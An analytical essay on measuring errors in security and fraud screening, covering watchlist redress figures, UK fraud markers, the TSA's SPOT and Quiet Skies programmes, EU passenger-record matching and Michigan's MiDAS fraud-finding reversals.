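Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. Between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023, it received roughly 20,000 inquiries from U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents. Only 289, or 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officers had mistaken for someone on it.

The redress programme handles about 69 inquiries for every one that concerns the watchlist. Most of the others come from travellers who had run into something else, such as random screening. Secrecy may partly explain this ratio, since a traveller whom officers picked at random can't rule out the watchlist as the cause.

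GAO gives the results of the 289. The last column sets out what could lie behind each.

| Result | Inquiries | Share | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% | The listing was justified, or the review relied on the same mistaken information |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% | The listing was wrong from the start, or it was right and circumstances changed |
| Misidentified | 21 | 7% | The person was never on the list |
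| Downgraded | 9 | 3% | The person never belonged in the stricter subset, or the threat had diminished |

Excluding the 21 people who were never on the list leaves 268 inquiries, 33% of which led to removal. The Board also counted 268 listed Americans who sought redress in 2022 and 2023, and roughly a third of them came off the list. Both reports evidently used the same records, so the Board's figure doesn't independently confirm GAO's.

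Suppose officials listed a man in 2015 for sending money to a militant group, then removed him in 2022 because he had long since stopped. The removal doesn't make the 2015 decision a mistake. But if they removed him because they discovered that the money had always gone to his cousin's bakery, he should never have been on the list. He would be one of the 88 in either case, and GAO doesn't say how many removals were of each type.

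The older figures also mix people listed by mistake with people who were rightly listed at first and later removed. In 2005, the screening center handled 112 redress cases referred by other agencies. Nineteen involved misidentified people and eight had nothing to do with the list. Of the 85 people who were on it, the center removed 31, updated the records of 6 and made no change for 48. GAO called the 31 "mistakenly listed", but according to a note below its table, the center had been right to list a few of them at first and was already removing them before they complained.

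Those 31 were 36% of the listed people who complained in 2005, so the removal rate was about the same as in 2021–2023. The rate also depends on who complains, so this similarity doesn't show that the list stayed equally accurate.

A result of "no change" is just as ambiguous. Suppose an informant with a grudge has falsely named a woman as a fundraiser for terrorists. She knows only that officers search her whenever she flies. She sends in a copy of her passport, which proves who she is but does not rebut the informant. The reviewers consult the agency that nominated her, find the informant's statement in its file and leave her on the list.

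### People who never ask

The watchlist contains more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to the Board. If the Board and GAO define Americans the same way, fewer than one in twenty of the Americans on the list sought redress in the 22 months GAO examined.

Even if reviewers judged all 268 cases correctly, the share of the 6,000 listings that were no longer justified could be anywhere from 1.5% to 97%. The lower figure assumes that everyone who didn't inquire belonged on the list, and the upper figure assumes that none of them did. If the 33% removal rate applied to everyone on the list, about 2,000 Americans would have been listed without good reason.

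The share of flagged people who are innocent could be lower or higher among those who don't inquire. Somebody planning an attack would probably avoid writing to a security agency, which suggests that the people who do write are more often innocent. But many innocent people don't write either, because they rarely fly, assume that the searches are random or are afraid of drawing attention to themselves.

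The redress programme also covers only travel problems. Police officers check the watchlist when they stop drivers, and the FBI instructs them to approach a listed driver with caution and not to mention the list. A driver frightened by such a stop may never connect it with terrorism screening, and couldn't use the programme to complain about it even if they did.

GAO's redress figures exclude foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the list and have fewer ways to find a mistake. In 2006, GAO reported that a consular officer who refused a visa on terrorism grounds normally couldn't explain why, and that the applicant had no right of appeal.

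### What applicants learn

The government's reply to an inquiry doesn't reveal whether the person was on the watchlist. In 2006, the TSA told applicants in a standard letter that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, without saying whether there were any. Someone who had just been taken off the watchlist could therefore get much the same letter as someone officers had picked at random.

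U.S. persons on the No Fly List have more rights. If an airline refuses to let them board, they can ask the redress programme to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to give reasons. They can then submit evidence, and the head of the TSA makes the final decision. In the period GAO examined, nine people asked for this information. One was moved to a less restrictive subset, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person made a final appeal and stayed on the list.

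When someone who has already sought redress sues, the screening center reviews the case again. It asks the relevant agencies for any new information, gives them ten days to reply, and may then remove the person from the list. Redress without a lawsuit had no overall time limit, and GAO recommended setting one.

GAO also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year, and that the screening center monitor whether its own regular reviews happen on time. The agencies that commented accepted all the recommendations addressed to them, but 23 of the 24 were still open in August 2025, five months after GAO made them.

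Regular reviews could provide better evidence than redress because they cover people who never complain. If reviewers recorded how many listings each review ended, and whether those listings had been wrong from the start or had become outdated, the government could publish both totals without naming anyone. GAO's public report contains no such totals. It also omits the number of Americans on the list, which agencies consider too sensitive to release, although the Board published an approximate figure.

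### The case for secrecy

The government has a serious reason not to tell people they are on the list. Doing so could reveal how investigators found them, and real suspects could then change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. If the redress office answered truthfully, ten people planning an attack could each file an inquiry, and the group would then send someone who wasn't on the list.

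The office also can't give a real answer only to applicants who aren't on the list, because anyone who didn't get one could infer that they were on it. It has to give all applicants the same non-answer, including the large majority whom the list has never affected.

Secrecy protects less when travellers can partly work out for themselves whether they were flagged. Someone whom an airline has turned away already has good reason to suspect a No Fly listing, so confirming it reveals little. Frequent flyers may also notice that officers repeatedly select them for extra screening. If officers pick 5% of passengers at random, the chance of picking a given passenger on five flights in a row is about one in three million.

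Such a traveller knows the cause isn't chance, but it could be a customs violation or a criminal record. That hint may be enough to keep a careful terrorist away from airports, but an innocent person still doesn't know which accusation to answer.

The Board proposed two compromises. The government would tell Americans they are on the Selectee List if they file a complaint after several extra screenings. It would also consider letting lawyers with security clearance read the classified evidence on a client's behalf. In the invented case of the woman and the informant, such a lawyer could point out the grudge without the government revealing the informant's name to her. The second compromise would help only people who can find and pay a cleared lawyer.

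### What the Board left out

The Board also confirmed that the government puts acquiring new information about terrorism ahead of reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate, which can let outdated entries build up. It therefore recommended regular checks of whether each record is still current and reliable. It also wanted agencies to test whether recording "mitigating information", which probably means facts in a person's favour, makes the list more accurate.

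Readers can't fully judge these proposals because the agencies prevented the Board from publishing some details, including information similar to what it had released before. The Board is also in a weak position to press for the proposals. It had only one member left by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

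Just Security criticises the Board for avoiding the more basic question of whether the list is useful at all. The writers had already called for measures of its usefulness in their Brennan Center report. A Senate committee report quoted by CBS News similarly complains that agencies do not frequently assess whether their screening practices are effective.

This criticism seems fair. Better reviews would remove people who don't meet the reasonable-suspicion standard, but they wouldn't show whether the standard picks out dangerous people or whether the list stops attacks. In the Board's defence, a useful measure would be hard to design, since attacks are rare and the list may deter some that nobody hears about.

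### Closed bank accounts and fraud markers

Several people have alleged that being on the watchlist led to frozen bank accounts, according to Just Security. Banks also can't always tell customers about their own suspicions. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them for suspected money laundering if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them.

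These bans make mistakes harder to find. A bank can ask a cardholder about a doubtful payment, but if it suspects money laundering, asking may warn the customer. The bank may then close the account without explaining why, and the customer has to guess which payment led to the closure.

Fraud databases can spread one firm's suspicion to many others. British banks and lenders share one called Cifas, where a member can record a "marker" against somebody it suspects of fraud. Other members see the marker when that person applies for an account or a loan.

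Members recorded more than 206,000 cases of "misuse of facility" in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026). This category includes people accused of letting criminals move money through their accounts. The rise could reflect more fraud, better detection or more mistakes. Gherson, a law firm that advises people on challenging markers, says a growing number of people contact it about wrongful markers, but it would hear mainly from those who feel wronged.

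The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Its decision *DRN 5786086* sets out the Cifas rules for recording a fraud marker. The firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted fraud, and evidence good enough to take to the police with confidence. It shouldn't record a marker against a customer who received stolen money unwittingly.

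But firms don't have to prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6276539*, a man complained about a marker Barclays had placed after a mortgage application that included an altered bank statement. The ombudsman let the marker stand because Barclays had reasonably suspected that he had attempted fraud. As with the watchlist, a review that upholds a flag may establish only that the suspicion was reasonable.

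A customer may not learn about a marker for a long time. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6200652* concerns a woman whose accounts received three payments in September 2023 that other people later reported as scams. She told her bank, Halifax, that the money came from a family friend. Halifax closed her account, and she found out only later that it had also recorded a marker. When she complained in 2025, the bank defended its original decision, and she had to defend herself over payments from about two years earlier.

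Another man learned of a marker after his bank told him it was closing his account. He asked Cifas for his records and discovered that a different firm, VFS, had accused him of applying for finance with altered bank statements. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6096637*, he denied making the application and suspected that a fraudster had used documents he had supplied for earlier loan applications. To investigate, VFS asked him for a selfie and a copy of his driving licence, and he was at first unwilling to send them. Misidentified air travellers also have to give the authorities more personal information to show that they are someone else.

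Small sums can lead to a marker too. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6164429*, an 18-year-old opened an account with the bank Zopa in July 2025 to sell tickets. A payment of £140 arrived the next day, and the sender disputed it almost immediately. Because the account holder had already spent the money, Zopa suspected fraud, closed the account and recorded a marker. The ombudsman's investigator at first thought the payment might just be part of a dispute between a buyer and a seller. A bank's records can look the same whether a ticket seller cheated the buyer or the buyer changed their mind.

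Bank customers have an advantage over people on the watchlist. They can ask Cifas what it holds about them, and the ombudsman can examine the firm's evidence and order it to remove a marker. The ombudsman doesn't always order removal. Louth (2026), in *DRN 5909890*, accepted that a marker "can impact someone considerably" but found that the bank Monzo had acted fairly in recording one and closing the customer's account.

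The Financial Ombudsman Service found in the customer's favour in 27% of the complaints it resolved from October to December 2025, or 31% excluding motor finance. Those figures cover all products, from insurance to loans, so the rate for fraud markers could be quite different. Even a separate rate for markers would cover only customers who had discovered one, complained to the firm and then gone to the ombudsman.

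## Official evaluations of security screening programmes

Redress deals with one complaint at a time, so it can't show whether a screening programme finds dangerous people. Governments sometimes commission a formal evaluation to find out. The fullest public record concerns Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which the TSA ran at American airports. In SPOT, human officers watched passengers and added up points from a list. It didn't use AI, but software that scored passengers from camera footage would be just as hard to evaluate.

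### How SPOT worked

By 2012, the TSA had about 3,000 SPOT officers at 176 airports, at a cost of about $200 million a year, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013). It trained them to recognise 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, each worth a certain number of points. A passenger could go through three stages:

1. Two officers watched the queue, spoke briefly to passengers and added up points. They spent less than 30 seconds on an average passenger.
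2. If a passenger reached a first threshold, the officers searched the passenger and their bags, checked their documents and made casual conversation. They added more points if they saw further signs. This took about 13 minutes.
3. If the total passed a second threshold, or the officers found something like a false passport, they called the police, who could question, release or arrest the passenger.

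In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports flagged about 61,000 passengers for a search. They referred about 8,700 of them (14%) to the police, who arrested 365 (0.6% of those flagged).

The rate at which officers flagged people ranged from zero to 26 times per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. The TSA pointed out that airports have different kinds of passengers, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret the same behaviour differently.

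### The 2011 validation study

The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, hired a contractor to compare SPOT with random searches. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports searched 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT.

The study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they carried a false document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if they were arrested. It reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find such a passenger, depending on which outcome was measured. A department official told Congress the figure was nine.

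GAO obtained the data and concluded that the study couldn't show whether SPOT worked. One of its main objections was to how the study compared arrests. Officers called the police when a passenger's points reached a set total, which was the same for both groups. Passengers chosen by SPOT kept the points that had led to their search, while those chosen at random usually started with few or none.

Suppose the first threshold is 6 points and the second is 10. SPOT selects one passenger with 6 points, and another is selected at random and starts with none. Each then shows signs worth 4 points while officers search them. The passenger selected by SPOT now has 10 points and meets a police officer, who may check for outstanding warrants. The passenger selected at random has 4 points and boards the plane without that check, even if there is a warrant for their arrest.

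This difference alone could produce a large apparent advantage. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 has a warrant in both groups, and the police find every warrant they look for. If officers refer 14% of SPOT passengers and 1% of random ones to the police, the police will make 14 arrests per 100,000 SPOT passengers and one per 100,000 random ones. SPOT would seem 14 times better at finding wanted people, although it chose them no better than random selection did.

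The reasons for arrest suggest that something like this happened. Every arrested passenger in the random group had a false document or a prohibited or illegal item. Most of those in the SPOT group were arrested for other reasons, such as warrants, public drunkenness or suspected illegal entry. When the study left out arrests, SPOT was only "slightly more likely" than random selection to find false documents and prohibited or illegal items, according to a footnote in GAO's report. It is unclear how this fits with a minimum ratio of four, because GAO had to omit the detailed results from its public report.

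### Which flaws could be repaired

GAO also objected that the study collected its data unevenly. The study began with 24 airports and added 18 in July 2010, when it was falling short of the number of random searches it needed. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches. If fewer high-risk people travel in summer, random selection would look worse than it is.

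GAO's monthly totals show how large this error could be. The imbalance was greatest in May, which had 8.2% of the SPOT searches and 2.8% of the random ones. Even if every high-risk passenger had travelled in May, the timing alone would have made SPOT look only 2.9 times better. Differences between airports could add to that, but the effect of timing is probably minor compared with that of the unequal chance of meeting the police.

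Some of the supposedly random selection wasn't random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and searched the seventh passenger. Others left out types of passenger whom local managers thought it unreasonable to search. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months of the study.

A better study could have avoided all but one of the main flaws.

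| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| Local officials volunteered their airports and chose which checkpoints took part | Draw airports, checkpoints and hours at random |
| Random searches were concentrated in three months | Search both groups in fixed proportions at every airport, every month |
| Some officers chose the "random" passengers themselves | Have a computer choose them |
| Officers knew why they were searching each passenger, and may have searched random ones less carefully | Have one team choose passengers and another search them without knowing the reason |
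| SPOT passengers needed fewer extra points before officers called the police | Call the police about both groups for the same reason, such as an illegal item |
| The outcomes stood in for terrorism | None |

The contractor had proposed drawing the airports from a list of 143, but this would have taken more time and effort. An analyst could correct for the uneven timing after the study by giving more weight to random searches from the under-represented months, but could not correct for careless searches, because the passengers have left with whatever the officers missed.

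The department defended the study partly by saying that its expert panel agreed with the results. The panel's 12 members met for one day to assess the finished study. For security reasons, the TSA didn't show them the data, the list of signs or the full final report. Several complained that this hampered their work.

### Smugglers in place of attackers

Unlike the study's other flaws, its use of proxy outcomes cannot be fixed. Attackers are so rare that even a much larger study would probably have included none, so this one counted drugs, false documents and arrests, which are common enough to compare.

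A proxy is useful only if the programme finds the real target about as well as it finds the proxy. A drug smuggler who fears a search may sweat and look away. An attacker might be more frightened, or might be calm because they have accepted that they will die. SPOT could be nine times better than chance at finding smugglers and no better than chance at finding attackers, or the other way round.

GAO cites a 2008 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The report criticised earlier research for counting the discovery of drug smugglers or people with warrants as success in finding terrorists. GAO also cites the National Research Council, which found that scientific support for linking outward signs to a person's state of mind was strongest for simple emotions such as fear, weak for deception and nonexistent for terrorist intent.

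The department replied that SPOT looks for fear and stress and doesn't try to identify liars or terrorists specifically. That aim would be easier to test, since researchers can measure whether officers recognise a frightened person. But under the TSA's strategic plan, the programme must find people who intend to do harm. Spotting fear helps with that only if attackers are more visibly afraid than the many passengers who are late, ill or nervous about flying.

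Research on lie detection also gives little reason to expect a large effect. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies, which found that people judge whether someone is lying with an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. If observers were equally accurate with lies and truths, their judgement that someone was lying would raise the odds of it by only about 17%. The department objected that laboratory studies don't resemble airports. GAO answered that some of the studies covered situations with serious consequences, such as a police interview with an accused murderer.

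A small study of a similar programme in another country shows how even a randomly selected comparison group can mislead. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to be sent for further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the programme's apparent success had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

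The validation study also tested the individual signs, using reports on 247,630 passengers whom SPOT had flagged since 2006. It found that 14 of the 41 signs it examined were associated with a high-risk outcome. GAO reanalysed the data and found 18, along with 20 signs that were negatively associated with at least one such outcome. A few signs were on both lists because they were positively associated with one outcome and negatively associated with another.

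The 20 negative results don't prove that those signs pointed officers towards safer passengers, because everyone in the data had already reached the first threshold. Suppose one useless sign carries enough points to trigger a search by itself, while most passengers without it need several useful signs to reach the threshold. Among searched passengers, those with the useless sign would then be high-risk less often than the rest, even if the sign were equally common among all kinds of people in the queue. The records were also incomplete, because officers could enter only eight behaviours per passenger. GAO itself thought the data too unreliable to show whether the signs worked.

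Officials said that air marshals had also passed 50 to 60 SPOT cases to other agencies to check for possible terrorist links, but those agencies rarely, if ever, told the TSA what they found. In the three cases the TSA documented, police questioned passengers carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash and allowed them to fly. Reporting the results back to the TSA would have been an easy improvement, though 60 cases would still be too few to measure how well SPOT found terrorists.

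### Quiet Skies

The TSA's Quiet Skies programme chose passengers by rules instead of by watching them. It started in 2012 to give extra screening to passengers who were unknown to the TSA but might pose a higher risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. The rules used travel patterns and other factors based on intelligence, according to *TSA Program to Protect Aviation from High Risk Passengers Failing* by the campaign group Judicial Watch. From March 2018, air marshals also watched these passengers in airports and on flights, and recorded what they saw.

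The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited Quiet Skies and concluded that the TSA hadn't developed goals or measures that could show whether the programme was effective (DHS OIG, 2020). The trade publication HSToday reports that the TSA had set conditions for running it, such as reviewing the rules every quarter and limiting how often a passenger could face extra screening. These conditions restrained the programme, but meeting them wouldn't show whether the rules picked out dangerous people.

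The auditors also learned that software faults had kept some passengers on the list after they should have been removed. They recommended regular checks that the system flagged everyone who fitted the rules and that those passengers received the extra screening. Such checks would catch software faults but would not show whether the rules themselves were useful.

The TSA accepted the recommendations and promised to set up an oversight council. A comparison with randomly selected passengers would also have been possible, since Quiet Skies passengers were searched. It would have had the same problem with proxy outcomes as the SPOT study, but it could at least have shown whether the rules found more weapons or false documents than random selection would.

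In June 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed Quiet Skies, saying that it cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist (The Washington Times, 2025). She also said that the Biden administration had used it against political opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, denied this (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). Democrats on the equivalent Senate committee warned against misrepresenting the records for partisan ends but agreed that the lack of transparency about such lists deserves scrutiny (HSGAC Minority, 2025).

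The dispute matters for evaluation because officials who add or remove people by hand change what the results measure. A search that finds nothing on a passenger whom an official added for political reasons isn't evidence against the travel rules. An auditor would need a log showing which rule selected each passenger and who overrode it. The public can't check even the rules, because the published audit redacts how many there were and what they looked like (Harper, 2025, *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*).

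### What zero stopped attacks can show

If a security screening programme has never caught an attacker, that reveals little about whether it works, because there may have been no attackers to catch.

Suppose that, without Quiet Skies, somebody would try to attack an American plane once every 20 years on average. Quiet Skies ran for about 13 years. If attempts are independent, the chance of none in that time without the programme is e^(−13/20), or about 52%.

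| What the programme does | Chance of 13 years with no attack and nobody caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| Catches every attacker but deters none | 52% |
| Deters every attacker | 100% |

Thirteen uneventful years therefore can't distinguish a useless programme from a perfect detector, because neither had anything to detect. They are slight evidence for deterrence, roughly doubling its odds against either alternative. The chance of an uneventful run under a useless programme would fall to 5% only after about 60 years, and only if the threat stayed the same throughout.

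Deterrence is also less plausible for Quiet Skies than for a visible checkpoint. The press revealed the programme in July 2018, about six years after it began. Until then, potential attackers might have feared airport security in general, but a programme they had never heard of couldn't have deterred them. If the programme could deter people only after 2018, the 13 years raise the odds of deterrence by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.9.

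Harper, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Quiet Skies brought "marginal or zero security gains", mainly because attacks on planes are too rare to reveal a pattern that a rule could use. Police, by contrast, can learn what burglary looks like from thousands of burglaries. The rarity of attacks is a better reason for doubt than the absence of arrests, because it would apply even if an attacker had turned up. The argument doesn't apply to rules based on specific intelligence, such as a report that a group is sending recruits along a particular route.

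### How many attacks must a programme avert?

When nobody can measure how much harm a programme prevents, analysts sometimes calculate how much it would have to prevent to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis. In the simplest version,

attacks averted per year needed to break even = annual cost / loss per attack

The TSA did an analysis of this kind for SPOT in 2012. GAO reports that the TSA assumed losses of $50 billion a year, equivalent to an annual attack on the scale of September 11, 2001. At a cost of $200 million a year, SPOT would have to avert $200 million / $50 billion = 0.004 such attacks a year, or one every 250 years, to break even.

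How easy that is depends on how many attacks there would be without the programme. The next table shows what share of those attacks SPOT would have to avert, not counting any that other security measures would have stopped.

| Loss per attack | One attack a year without SPOT | One every 20 years without SPOT |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.4% | 8% |
| $5 billion | 4% | 80% |
| $1 billion | 20% | 400%, which is impossible |

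The TSA's assumptions correspond to the most favourable cell. GAO objected that the agency hadn't explained how it chose its assumed frequency of attacks or why it considered only a catastrophic attack. Four of the 12 leading attack scenarios in the TSA's own aviation risk assessment were on the scale of September 11. The analysis also relied on the 2011 validation study for evidence that SPOT works, so that study's flaws affect it too.

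Break-even analysis can rule out a programme that would have to avert more attacks than anyone expects to justify its cost, but it is a much weaker argument in favour of one. Nobody can prove that a programme averts less than one attack in 250 years, so almost any measure passes if the assumed attack is terrible enough. Analysts can also credit several programmes with averting the same attack. If officers, body scanners and locked cockpit doors would each have stopped a particular hijacker, removing any one of them would have made no difference.

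The same calculation applies to Quiet Skies, which by Noem's account also cost $200 million a year. If an attack would cause $50 billion in losses, the programme would pay for itself by averting one every 250 years on average, and at that rate it would have a 95% chance of averting none in 13 years. If an attack would cause $1 billion in losses, it would need to avert one every five years, and the chance of averting none in 13 years would be only about 7%. The claim that Quiet Skies stopped nobody is therefore a serious objection if losses are likely to be near $1 billion per attack, but a very weak one if they are likely to be near $50 billion.

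The cost is also debatable. HSToday reports that the TSA's intelligence office spent only about $1.2 million on Quiet Skies in its first six years. The $200 million presumably paid mostly for air marshals' time. If the marshals would otherwise have flown on other flights, the programme's extra cost and break-even point were much lower. The real loss would then be whatever those marshals could have prevented on the other flights.

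### Counting encounters with people on the watchlist

Agencies often report a programme's activity because they can't report what it prevents. In 2007, GAO found that American agencies had matched people to the terrorist watchlist 53,218 times between December 2003 and May 2007. Some matches led to an arrest or a refusal of entry, but officers most often questioned the person and let them go.

GAO nevertheless concluded that the list had helped to combat terrorism. The list gave officers information about the people they encountered, and officers questioned suspects about their movements and contacts and passed the details to investigators. Questioning and releasing a suspect can therefore be useful, since following them may reveal more than turning them away.

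The number of encounters doesn't measure how often this happened. A lorry driver on the list who regularly crosses the Canadian border produces a new encounter with each crossing. The count also grows with the list, which expanded from about 158,000 records in June 2004 to 755,000 in May 2007 (a person with several aliases has several records). If officials added 100,000 harmless people who each met a border guard or traffic officer once every ten years, there would be 10,000 more encounters a year, but nobody would be safer.

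GAO based its conclusion on the recorded outcomes and interviews with officials whose agencies use the list. It didn't review the evidence against the people listed, and the CIA declined to meet its auditors. In a stronger test, auditors would take a random sample of encounters and ask investigators what new information each one gave them. The auditors could do this in secret and publish only the totals.

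### False matches in European passenger records

Europe's best-known official figure on passenger screening concerns false matches. Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each country. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria officials set in advance. A person must review each match before the authorities act on it.

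In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group (C-817/19). According to the judgment, reviewers rejected the match for at least five out of every six people the software had matched in 2018 and 2019. The Court considered this a substantial number of errors but upheld the system on the condition that human review works properly. It also restricted how countries may use the data.

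The precision of the automatic matches was therefore at most about 17%. It could be much lower, because a match that passes review only gives the authorities a reason to look further. Suppose the software matches 600 people, reviewers reject 500, and the police find grounds to act against 20 of the other 100. Then about 3% of the original matches give the police grounds to act.

As with the watchlist, reviewers can settle cases of mistaken identity fairly easily. But when a passenger does fit a suspicious travel pattern, the booking record can't show why they made the trip.

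The Court also held that countries may not use self-learning AI to set or change the criteria. One of its reasons was that people might be unable to explain why such a system had matched a particular passenger, making it hard for a reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it.

### Looking for misses

Agencies can measure some misses with covert tests, in which inspectors pose as passengers and try to get a mock weapon or bomb through security. The inspectors know what they are carrying, so every test has a known correct answer. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at TSA checkpoints. That is a miss rate of 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%, so even a small number of tests can expose a serious weakness.

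The result applies only to the methods the inspectors tried. If they used the best hiding places they knew, ordinary criminals might succeed less often than the inspectors did, though a well-trained attacker might know better places. Covert tests also don't measure false positives, so a checkpoint that searched every passenger by hand would do very well in them.

These tests are also much better suited to scanners than to behaviour detection. A mock bomb can look like a real one on an X-ray screen, but an inspector who faces no serious consequences if caught won't feel an attacker's fear. If SPOT officers failed to notice the inspector, they may have been bad at recognising fear, or the inspector may not have been afraid. For a system like Quiet Skies, testers could insert invented bookings that copy the journeys of past attackers. This would show whether the rules flag those journeys, but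 the next attacker may travel differently.

Investigators can also work backwards from known offenders. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), auditors checked whether people later charged with terrorism offences had passed through airports with SPOT officers, partly to see whether the TSA could learn from recordings of their behaviour. Such a passenger isn't necessarily a miss, since someone involved in a plot may have nothing to hide on a particular flight. The method also leaves out offenders who were never identified.

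A second, independent check can also reveal misses. In the years before GAO's 2007 report, airlines compared passengers with the No Fly List before departure, and border officers checked the passenger lists of international flights again while the planes were in the air. The officers found a number of people on board who were on the No Fly List, and some of the planes had to divert. Domestic flights had no second check, so the TSA generally didn't know whether anyone on the list had boarded.

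## Mass reversals: what came out when hidden errors were exposed

The official evaluations of security screening judged whole programmes and did not reopen decisions about individual passengers. Occasionally, a lawsuit or public outcry forces an authority to reopen thousands of old flags. Benefits agencies are well placed to do this because they keep their files and can check years later where someone lived or worked. The resulting error rates depend heavily on which flags the authority reopens and how it counts people who never reply.

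### MiDAS and fraud by default

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how an accusation usually developed:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits people had received. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks.
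2. If wages and benefits overlapped, MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they thought they were entitled to benefits.
3. It recorded intentional fraud if the person didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It did the same if they chose certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they denied giving false information.
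4. It demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two or four times the amount, plus interest. If the person didn't pay, the agency seized tax refunds and wages.

Spreading the wages could create an overlap where there was none. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would treat her as earning $462 in every one of the 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked while claiming.

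Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it often sent the questionnaire to the last address given by people who had long since stopped claiming. People who had chosen electronic letters got an email that told them to check their account but did not mention fraud.

A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture where staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought such a finding too harsh.

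### Where the 93% comes from

Associated Press (2017) reported the best-known figure, which comes from the first part of the state's review. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) contains the final totals.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, computer only | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
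| Final review, computer only | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| Final review, staff involved | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| Final review, total | 62,784 | About 44,100 | 70% |

The arithmetic behind the 93% is correct, but the reviewers had covered only 22,427 of what the state then counted as about 53,600 cases. The error rate for the total could therefore have been anywhere from 39%, if all the other findings were right, to 97%, if they were all wrong. The final review narrowed this range and lowered the computer-only figure to 85%. If the final review included all the cases from the first, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer-only findings that the final review added.

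The final review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. With those cases included, MiDAS was involved in about 67,700 fraud findings, and people had appealed only 7% of them. The overall share of wrong findings was between 65% and 72%, depending on how those appeals ended.

Staff probably handled different cases from the software, and the line between the two groups is blurred, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not show that human review halved the errors. The agency classed 64% of the cases in its final review as resolved by computer, yet the court cites the agency's own estimate that only about 14.8% of findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated". Staff could move a case from one stage to the next and then apply the same decision rules as the software. In one case, an employee typed in answers that a man had given on paper two years earlier, and about four hours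 later MiDAS closed the case as fraud.

Staff relied on the same faulty inputs. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of the findings that involved staff. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged someone's quarterly wages, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

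In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. The 85% is therefore the share of computer-only fraud findings that the agency could not support, and the share of people who owed nothing was lower. The distinction mattered to claimants because a fraud finding could add a large penalty. The agency demanded $7,095 from Patti Jo Cahoo and added a $28,380 penalty for fraud, a finding it later overturned.

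FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the state auditor's finding that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. The other 92% includes findings that judges modified or sent back to the agency, as well as those they reversed or dismissed. This figure covers only appealed findings, so it is subject to selection bias, and its closeness to 93% is a coincidence. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud.

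### How Michigan's errors came to light

The agency had warning signs. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Government Technology reports that, according to agency records, officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped relying on the software alone. The state fund that receives penalties and interest also grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). An agency that measured success by the fraud it found could have seen this growth as evidence that the system was working.

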